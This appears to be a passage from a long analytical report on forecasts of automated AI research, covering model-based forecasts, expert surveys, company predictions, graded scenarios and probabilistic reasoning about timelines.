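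The group used the same model and parameter ranges but kept only the minority of simulations in which AI's contribution matched the 1.7. Each simulation is a possible history of AI with its own parameter values. In the simulations the group kept, the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027, and AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

They then added a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the forecast arrival of SAR later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but most of the histories that met only the first condition were accelerating even faster.

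The group also made several forecasts without the full model.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered to a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift to software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the automation levels that Anthropic reports for its research tasks | Late 2027 |
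| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if AI can keep speeding up its own progress through software alone | Some time in 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The earlier date for uplift per ECI point is based on the assumption that all the speed-up from AI came in the past 12 months, and the later date is based on staff reports of their own uplift.

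Most of these methods depend on METR's findings, Anthropic's reports about itself, or both, so, as with the anchors, similar dates add less confidence than the number of methods suggests. The evidence for the 1.7 is also less public than the evidence for the acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the revision, notes that METR published the graph showing Anthropic's scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but much less of the evidence for AI's share.

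Filtering treats the 1.7 as an observation, although it rests partly on a guess. Suppose a forecaster accepts the model's 4% probability for the acceleration. She thinks METR would arrive at a figure this high 70% of the time if the acceleration were real and 15% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' theorem, she should then give the acceleration a probability of about 16%, whereas the filter in effect raises it to 100%.

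The surprise may show that the model was wrong, which would be a reason to doubt its date of February 2027 as well as its 4%. The surviving histories come from the same model, and some may have reached 1.7 through an unlikely combination of parameters that has little to do with what happened at Anthropic. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, which is a reason to prefer their later dates.

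Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the 1.7 figure. If Anthropic's computation for experiments had grown to twice its trend level, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI, which would account for about a quarter of the increase METR measured. He thinks something like this is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more machines. In that case AI assistance would be the reason for buying the machines, so the effects of AI assistance and extra computation are partly linked. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a company can't keep doubling its experiment computation relative to trend as easily as it can give every researcher a better model.

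Tadepalli also doubts that AI's uplift is large enough. He showed earlier that a 7-fold speed-up of researchers could explain most of the acceleration, and he now calculates that a company with such a speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3-fold. But the alternative in OpenAI's question was going back to an older model, GPT-5.2, so the speed-up compared with no AI must be larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is closer to the AI Futures Project's view but still puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%.

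### What the model may have got wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their surprise in both the model's parameter values and its structure, but reached no strong conclusions. Their calculations imply that, if METR is right, each extra ECI point has recently increased AI's uplift to software research by a larger factor than earlier points did. The model had predicted too little acceleration from systems as capable as those of 2026.

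The group had deliberately made the model more cautious on this point a year earlier. Its previous models accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company automates AI research and builds superintelligence in 2027. Those models forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a milestone slightly more demanding than AC. In June 2025, a physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal published a long critique of them.

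One of titotal's main objections was to the superexponential version of the time-horizon forecast, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years wherever it starts. The horizon reaches a working year in about 34 months if it starts at 15 minutes, and in about 39 months if it starts at 15 seconds. With steady doublings, the lower start would add 27 months instead of five. The forecast therefore depended much more on the assumed curve than on what AI could do at the time.

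Titotal also argued that the models overestimated how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives, and that the curves fitted the historical data poorly when extended backwards. More generally, titotal objected to presenting the scenario as the product of rigorous modelling when so little evidence supported the choice of curve.

The AI Futures Project had already begun to revise the models when the critique appeared. Titotal pointed out that the updated version predicted a superhuman coder years later than the story did. Lifland agreed that its medians were 2029 and 2030, but replied that it still gave a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027. That is a fair defence of taking 2027 seriously, though it doesn't address the argument about the curve. The group also maintained that its forecast was the best available and challenged critics to produce a better one.

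In December 2025 the group replaced the models and described several mistakes in the old ones. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the old time-horizon model with median settings had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 with superexponential growth, or September 2028 with exponential growth. The new one predicted December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference from the superexponential date came from reducing the effect of AI assistance before the milestone. The old model had not accounted for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug had inflated the speed-up from intermediate systems. Including computation for experiments in the model added about another year, slower growth in computation and staff added another, and new parameter estimates accounted for the rest.

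These corrections support titotal's complaint about early speed-ups. But the new model kept a superexponential curve as its central assumption, because the group still expected horizons to become infinite eventually. Less than a year later, the group concluded from METR's report that the new model had underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026. The old model was still flawed, because it had a bug and left out diminishing returns. A bad model can come close to the right answer when its errors offset each other, so one accurate date doesn't show that a model works.

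### What a model adds to a trend line

The full and simple models give fairly similar dates for AC. The simple model gives May 2028 with Kokotajlo's medians for its three parameters, and his August forecast, which relied mainly on the full model, gave a date six months earlier. Lowering today's uplift from 2 to 1.2 moves the simple model's date by a year. Better data on uplift would therefore improve a forecast of AC more than adding parameters would.

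There is also little evidence that modelling the feedback has made short-term forecasts more accurate. Across the three accelerating measures in Epoch AI's test, a pair of straight lines predicted better than curves that speed up continuously, though feedback that starts weak might take more than six months to show. Tadepalli objects that if better internal models gave a company a decisive advantage in research, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026. Instead it largely closed the gap in public models, although most observers thought its internal ones were weaker.

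Errors in a detailed model's inputs also affect its forecasts. Naam found that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% reliability. This comparison has the same problems as his other ratios, but even an error a tenth that size would change the meaning of a threshold such as a one-year horizon. Simulating the rest of the research process in more detail would not correct that error.

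A model is more useful than a trend line when the forecaster expects the causes of the trend to change. Extending the trend in past time horizons can't show what would happen if companies stopped doubling their research staff in 2029, or if AI automated coding while computation for experiments stayed scarce. METR's equations can be used to estimate the effect of the first change, and the AI Futures Model can be used for both. These estimates depend on guesses, but a critic can change a guess and see how much the forecast date changes.

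Forecasts beyond AC need some model of this kind, because there is no long trend in research taste to extend and the feedback becomes too strong to ignore. These forecasts are also the hardest to check. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion of AI research skill into general ability very rough. Tadepalli points out that METR's report contains no evidence on that step, which may depend on collecting data in fields outside AI. A forecast of SAR depends less on this conversion than a forecast of superintelligence does, because SAR concerns only AI research.

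The AI Futures Model also made a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. It gave a probability for how much of current progress was due to AI on a particular date, and the group reported the miss within days of METR's assessment. That assessment could not have contradicted a trend line for time horizons, which implies nothing about AI's contribution to progress. In the model's filtered version, half of the surviving histories reach SAR by February 2027, so about half will be wrong if the leading companies still need their human researchers that spring.

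## Expert forecasts and how they have fared

Many of the inputs to these models are guesses, so a forecaster can also skip the model and ask people directly for a date or a probability. Researchers do this with surveys, small panels and prediction platforms, and the heads of AI companies announce their own dates. Most of the questions are about AGI or the automation of all work, which are harder to achieve than autonomous successor development.

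### Surveys of AI researchers

Almost 3,000 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues answered the largest survey, in autumn 2023. They knew the technology well, but few had any training in forecasting. The medians were 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for "full automation of labor", when they can do the same for every occupation.

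These dates contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should also be better at every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates. This is a likelier explanation than economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues point to, because respondents to both questions were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Those who got the second question also considered particular occupations first, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the obstacles more vivid.

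Similarly, a question about automating every AI research task might get a much earlier answer than one about replacing every AI researcher. People's answers also imply later dates when they are asked how likely an event is within a certain number of years than when they are asked in which year it will reach a certain probability.

News reports often blur these distinctions. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) gives 2047 as the date for "every job", although the survey's forecast for jobs was 2116. The article also mentions a milestone closer to AI research, with respondents giving a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune an open-source language model without help. Agents were already doing this on PostTrainBench in March 2026.

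### Panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, questions the same people repeatedly for three years to see whether they change their minds, which a one-off survey can't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on other questions.

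In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI's help. If the experts thought success was equally likely in every year, their forecast implied a less than 10% chance of success so soon. This suggests that they underestimated the pace of progress, though one early success doesn't refute the forecast.

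The panel has since moved in that direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. They answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so even these forecasts do not reflect some of the most important evidence.

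The wording of one question also caused trouble. It asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge the speed of AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities. It corrected this after readers objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. A prediction of the panel's judgement can differ a lot from the probability of the outcome. For example, someone who is 80% sure that progress will be slow may expect nearly everyone to agree once it has been.

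Smaller groups can discuss a question in more depth. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, had put the chance of AGI by late 2042 at 32%. Samotsvety (2023) raised that estimate slightly. The group warned that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part.

On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability and change it at any time, and the site combines the entries. The questions have detailed criteria, so users can't easily disagree later about whether the event happened. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for AGI moved from about 50 years away to about five years after 2025, even for a version that requires robotics. But a platform's users change over time, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 essay, points out that this can move the aggregate even if nobody has changed their mind.

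### A pilot study of faster AI progress

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question closer to autonomous successor development. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), published by METR, reports how likely eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters thought it was that progress would become three times as fast. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The two-year period must begin by January 2027, so a burst of progress late in 2028 might come too late to count.

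| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | More than 18% | Less than 0.5% |

The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a year in which the world's energy use doubled or halved. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but they still disagreed. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

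METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, since the gap between the two groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Other evidence would help less. Neither group would have learned much from a high score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected one by 2027. The participating experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters still doubted it. They disagreed about how much replacing researchers would speed up progress, as well as when AI would replace them.

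With eight answers, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth, and one person can move it. Even if the eight had been a random sample, a 93% confidence interval for the median of all such experts would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. On several questions the answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so these intervals would be very wide. The sample wasn't random. METR invited people who had done technical AI research or had forecast AI progress, and only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. The study is useful for showing what people disagree about, but its 20% figure isn't a reliable estimate of what AI experts believe.

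### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, able to work alone for days or weeks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examining the prediction in November 2025, inferred that such systems could automate AI research almost completely. He proposed counting the prediction as false if AI systems clearly couldn't do so by the start of July 2027. Anthropic had not given a probability, so he assumed that its estimate was about 50%, while his own was 6%.

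Greenblatt didn't want to wait until 2027 to check Anthropic's forecast, so he worked out what should happen earlier if it was right. By September 2026, AI should usually complete engineering tasks that would take people many months. It should automate research engineering by December and all AI research by February 2027.

Anthropic's prediction is still open, but progress is behind its schedule. METR's November estimate of about 40 hours applies to tasks that are easy to check. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is to halve METR's figures for engineering work inside a company, which gives about 20 hours instead of many months. Greenblatt's own forecast was too cautious, because progress has been faster than the trend he relied on. He expected a METR horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, less than half the November estimate.

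Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has meanwhile moved to later dates. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably more. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws held for another year or two, which points to 2027 or 2028. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) quotes him in September as expecting AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year, a forecast that nobody could grade.

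Amodei had earlier made a more specific prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025. Greenblatt judged that this had not come true, and Anthropic's figure for May 2026 was only "more than 80%". The prediction was wrong about the date, but much closer to what happened than most people would have guessed when he made it.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive announced goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

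On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

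eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents still needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. They fit the definition, since interns work under direction, but they are far from working alone. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, adds that researchers hand over very little high-level planning.

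OpenAI therefore met its goal on time, but it chose the definition, collected the data and judged the result itself. The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI's agents do a large amount of research work, but weaker evidence that the company will meet its next goal, an automated researcher by March 2028, because that system will have to do more of the planning that people still do. OpenAI also wants that system to work under human supervision, so meeting the goal wouldn't mean that AI was developing its successors autonomously.

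### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario includes enough numerical predictions that it can be checked against events. In February 2026, its forecasters calculated a pace for each prediction. For example, if the scenario expected something to take six months and it took eight, the pace was 75%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%, with large differences between measures.

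| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Time horizons were harder to grade because the original chart contained an error. They grew 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters had intended to predict, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published curve. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method, and is 75% if one averages the individual predictions directly instead of grouping them by type first.

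By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90%. Part of the rise came from new data, but the forecasters had also removed some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. SWE-bench scores had risen only a fifth as far as predicted, so removing that prediction raised the average even without faster progress. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that the grade for AI's uplift to research was low because they had mostly lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping, rather than how quickly its help was growing.

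Lifland and colleagues also listed clear misses in August. China had not merged its AI projects, as the scenario predicted it would, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI. They calculated that if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027. In November, they used METR's assessment to calculate that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

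A pace below 100% doesn't mean that the forecasters' main expectation was wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author described the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so he thought slower progress much more likely. The more serious limitation of a single pace figure is that it doesn't show whether the predictions that matter are coming true. Revenue and company valuations can be on schedule while AI is still poor at choosing experiments.

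### Forecasts that were too slow

Other forecasters expected too little progress. Cotra says she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 because she relied on the rate since 2019, roughly two doublings a year. Extrapolating the trend since 2024 from the same starting point of five hours would have given 43 hours, and using the trend for 2025 alone would have given 54. She concluded that she should probably have relied on the most recent year.

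In her retrospective, soon after Opus 4.6, she guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate of about 40 hours suggests that she overcorrected, although the new tasks make the comparison uncertain. The trend since 2024, which she had not fully trusted in January, was closest to METR's estimate.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. She defined this as the point at which firing every technical employee would slow progress by only 25%. With less than a month left in the year, this has not happened, as one would expect from a 10% forecast.

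Her longer-range forecasts have also moved earlier. In 2020 she built a model that estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* gives the model's median date for AGI as 2053 and calls even a later version's median of 2043 "on the late side".

Sceptics made larger errors over shorter periods. In the 2025 Transformer article, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, said AI was "very far" from doing fairly simple software tasks by itself. Within months, Opus 4.6 was completing half of METR's tasks that take people 12 hours.

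Forecasts in a single survey can also be too high on some questions and too low on others. Forecasters polled about AI progress in 2025 expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The same group expected AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overestimating benchmark scores shouldn't change the group's views much.

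### What a few results can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Checking this takes many predictions. If she makes ten 30% forecasts, anywhere from none to six of the events could plausibly happen even if she is perfectly calibrated. Telling her apart from someone whose "30%" events happen half the time would take about 40 independent predictions of this kind.

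Predictions about AI are rarely independent. If progress in 2026 is faster than expected, forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons will all be too low. *AI 2027* makes dozens of predictions, but most of them depend on the same assumption about the speed of progress, so they provide far fewer independent tests.

A single event is even weaker evidence of forecasting skill. Greenblatt gave a 94% chance that Anthropic's prediction would fail in July 2027, while his reading of Anthropic's view implies a 50% chance. Failure would therefore favour him by a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.5, or 1.9, and success would favour Anthropic by 0.5/0.06, or 8.3. The evidence against Greenblatt would be stronger if he were wrong because his forecast is more confident, but neither outcome would prove that one side reasons better.

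If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI systems will autonomously develop a successor by 2028, the outcome cannot show whether 30% was right, because there is only one first occurrence to check it against. Her record on shorter-term questions is relevant only if the same skills apply. Someone can be good at predicting next year's benchmark scores without knowing what score would show that a system could develop its successor.

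### Whether revisions follow a pattern

Another test doesn't require waiting for the event. If a forecaster gives it a 30% chance by 2030 but expects to say 40% next month, she should say 40% now. More precisely:

probability now = average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each

A forecaster may still think her probability is more likely to move in one direction, but a larger possible move in the other direction has to balance it. If her probability is now 30%, for example, she could expect a two-thirds chance that it falls to 20% and a one-third chance that it rises to 50%, because 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 50% = 30%.

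This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to a median. Someone who gives AGI a 7% chance every year always has a median about ten years away, so each year without AGI moves her median a year later even though her view hasn't changed. Published medians therefore allow only a rough test.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for AGI. The last row adds the change of about a year and a half that the project reported in April 2026.

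| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both moved to still earlier dates in August and November, though some of those forecasts were for AC or SAR. Overall, Kokotajlo changed his median 11 times, moving it earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. He reversed direction twice in ten opportunities. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of two or fewer reversals would be about 5%. Lifland reversed direction twice in nine opportunities, and the equivalent chance is about 9%.

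This suggests that they may revise too slowly, taking several small steps when the news justified one large one. But the evidence is weak, because all these forecasts concern a single event. The two men also work together and react to the same news, and other forecasters in the 2026 essay on changing timelines likewise moved their dates back in 2025 and forward in 2026. Even a perfect forecaster would revise in the same direction many times if the truth turned out to be something she had thought unlikely, since the rule concerns only what she can predict beforehand.

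By early 2025, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved from 2070 to 2027 without ever moving later. Over the next year, his median moved almost four years later, which is another reason for caution about extrapolating the revisions.

### Who forecasts, and what they gain

People who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to make a career of forecasting it. In 2021, Lifland tried to correct for this bias by discounting the early dates common among people in AI safety, and his median was 2060. His median is now decades earlier. The correction was reasonable, but nobody knew how large it should be, and his seems to have been much too large.

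Heads of AI companies gain more directly from predicting early dates, which helps them attract investors and staff and persuade governments to take them seriously. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims may be made "with at least one eye on ...". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) himself gave avoiding "talking your book", or promoting what one stands to profit from, as a reason for saying little about AI's benefits.

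But companies can also gain from forecasting later dates. An early forecast may alarm customers and invite regulation, and under Anthropic's safety policy, admitting that research has doubled in speed would trigger new obligations. Sceptics have interests too. Erdil's company was building training data for automating software engineering, which would be worth less if AI could already do the job.

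A motive doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. The AI Futures Project reports that some researchers at AI companies expect automated AI research soon and say so in private as well as in public, which is hard to explain as marketing. It gives their views a little weight, because if nobody at these companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Outsiders can learn more from statements that companies would rather not make. In the same post that announced its research intern, OpenAI disclosed that its agents needed help with most of their longer successful tasks. That disclosure is one of the more credible things a company has published about how close it is to automating AI research.

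## Giving weight to outcomes that are plausible but unobserved

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Its private central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x, and Brinsa adds that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic therefore put the chance of a speedup above 2x at less than 50%, but privately called it plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

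Forecasters need to distinguish between an outcome being possible, nobody having ruled it out, and how probable it is. An outcome is possible if nothing we know about the world prevents it. Nobody has ruled it out if nobody has strong enough evidence to exclude it. Its probability is how strongly someone should expect it, given everything they know. It is possible that an AI system will autonomously develop its successor in 2027, because people already build successors and no known law stops a machine from doing the same work. Nobody has ruled this out either, but both statements would be true whether its probability was 2% or 60%.

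### Two opposite mistakes

Never having seen an event is a good reason to expect that it won't happen only if it would probably have shown itself by now. AI could speed up research a great deal before it does all of it, and METR criticised Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 for overlooking this. A forecaster who watches only for full automation could see nothing until the year it happened. Well-informed people can also underestimate acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

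The opposite mistake is to think an outcome likely because somebody has described it vividly. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though an invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. An extra detail can make a story more convincing by supplying a cause, even though it can't make the story more probable.

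The *AI 2027* scenario includes many details. Suppose a reader thought there was a 40% chance that AC would arrive by the end of 2027 and, if it did, a 25% chance that China would have merged its AI projects first, as the scenario predicted. She should have given only a 10% chance to both happening. China's failure to merge its projects on schedule was a reason to reject the scenario, but hardly a reason to lower the 40%, because AC doesn't depend on what China does.

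Sceptics can make a related mistake by splitting an outcome into steps and multiplying their separate probabilities. Suppose an AI system has to write the code, run the training, choose the experiments, interpret them and judge whether the new system is better, and each step has a 60% chance of being within reach by 2028. Multiplying gives 8%. But we should estimate the probability of each later step assuming that AI can already do the earlier ones, and a system that chooses experiments well can probably interpret them too. If the first step has a 60% chance and each later one has a 90% chance given the steps before it, the total is 39%. Even that is too low if AI could build a successor without one of the steps.

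### Averaging over models that could all be wrong

A forecaster who has two conflicting models doesn't have to pick one. She can weight each by her probability that it is roughly right, and keep some weight for an open remainder, the possibility that neither is. Suppose she gives 40% to a model that puts the event at 80%, 40% to one that puts it at 10%, and 20% to the remainder. If neither model is right, she thinks the event has a 30% chance. Then:

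0.4 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 42%

The 30% can't come from either model. She might base it on a survey or a base rate, and it will usually be the least reliable number in the calculation. But raising the probability of the event if both models are wrong from 0% to 100% would only raise the total from 36% to 56%. The table shows how the total changes with the remainder's weight and probability when the two models share the rest of the weight equally.

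| Weight on the remainder | Event at 5% if neither model is right | At 30% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 44% | 47% |
| 20% | 37% | 42% | 48% |
| 40% | 29% | 39% | 51% |

Leaving the remainder out gives 45%, but this amounts to assuming that when both models fail, the event is as likely as their average forecast.

The probability a forecaster reserves for a model being wrong matters most when the model gives an extreme answer. The AI Futures Model had given a less than 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's findings later implied. Suppose a forecaster thought the model had an 80% chance of being roughly right, and that such an acceleration had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. Her probability of the acceleration would have been 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%, or 9.2%, with 6 of those 9.2 points coming from the case where the model is wrong. If she then accepts METR's findings, her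 probability that the model is wrong should rise from 20% to 6/9.2, or 65%, and she should rely more on her beliefs that don't depend on the model.

### Why unknown factors might delay the date

Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project made a similar adjustment in August 2026. With his settings, the group's model gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He didn't describe an open remainder, but one would produce the same numbers. If the model has a 25% chance of being badly wrong, and AC in that case has a 30% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2035, then:

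- by January 2030, 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%;
- by January 2035, 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

Halstead thought unknown factors should move the median later. The best argument for this is that models of research leave out steps, and a missing step usually adds time. One example is the training delay the group added to its model that month. A project also can't finish before its slowest necessary part, so a bad surprise in one part can delay the whole project, while a good surprise in one part may not make it finish sooner.

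Some of Halstead's cut would make sense even if surprises were equally likely in both directions. Being less sure of a date spreads the probability over more years, which lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. Someone who lowers a 70% probability for 2030 because she distrusts the model should consider raising a 2% probability for next year for the same reason.

Surprises have pointed to both later and earlier dates. The group's older model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028. Eli Lifland had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown problems, and in August he was glad he had. He added less time to the newer model's forecast because the group had tested that model better. METR's assessment of Anthropic then brought a surprise that suggested an earlier date. Halstead had listed things that might bring AC forward, including heavier spending on computers than the model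 assumed.

Adding a modest delay therefore seems reasonable for a model built from parts. It is harder to justify for a trend line, because the trend already reflects the effect of past obstacles. Only a new kind of obstacle, such as a shortage of useful training data, is a reason to add time.

### What a year without the event shows

Suppose a forecaster gives autonomous successor development a 60% chance by the end of 2028, with 20 points on 2027 and 40 on 2028. If 2027 passes without it, she removes the 20 points and rescales what is left:

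(60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 50%

Her probability that the event will happen by the deadline has fallen from 60% to 50%, but her probability that it will happen in 2028 has risen from 40% to 50%. She can therefore have more reason to prepare for the coming year even though she is less confident about the deadline.

How far her forecast falls depends on how much probability she had put on the year that has passed. If she had put 50 of the 60 points on 2027, it would fall to 20%, but if she had put only 5 points there, it would fall only to 58%. Readers can't hold a forecaster to either figure if she gives 60% by the end of 2028 without saying how it divides between the years.

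A year without the event also changes how much to trust each model. Take the 42% average again, with the end of 2028 as the deadline. Suppose the model at 80% assigns 40 percentage points of that to 2027, the model at 10% assigns 4, and the remainder assigns 10. If the event doesn't happen in 2027, the weight on the first model falls from 40% to 30%, the weight on the second rises to 48%, and the forecast drops to 28%.

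All this assumes that we would know if the event had happened. When METR judged Claude Opus 4.6, it relied partly on the absence of public reports that the model was automating research and development in any key domain. That absence was informative because many people were using the model. Suppose a reader had started at 5% and thought that, if the model had this ability, there was a 90% chance that someone would have reported it by then. The lack of reports would lower her estimate to about 0.5%. But the first system to develop its successor will probably be one that only the company's own staff can use. For such a model, she might put the chance of hearing about the ability at 20%, and the same lack of reports would lower her estimate only to 4%.

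### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Companies face the same problem when they decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the company's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests.

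Such tests are much better at ruling an ability out than at establishing it. A model that fails a task easier than the dangerous one almost certainly can't do the dangerous one. Once models pass every test, the company can no longer rule the danger out, but it hasn't learned how probable the danger is. The opinions of 16 employees don't establish that probability either. Even if all 16 had said that the model fell short, by the rule of three, nearly a fifth of similar staff could still disagree.

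METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but not its argument. METR would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original version. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports persuaded it to agree. But much of that evidence appeared after the model's release, and a company needs a sound safety argument before then. METR therefore asked for measurements that would give earlier warning.

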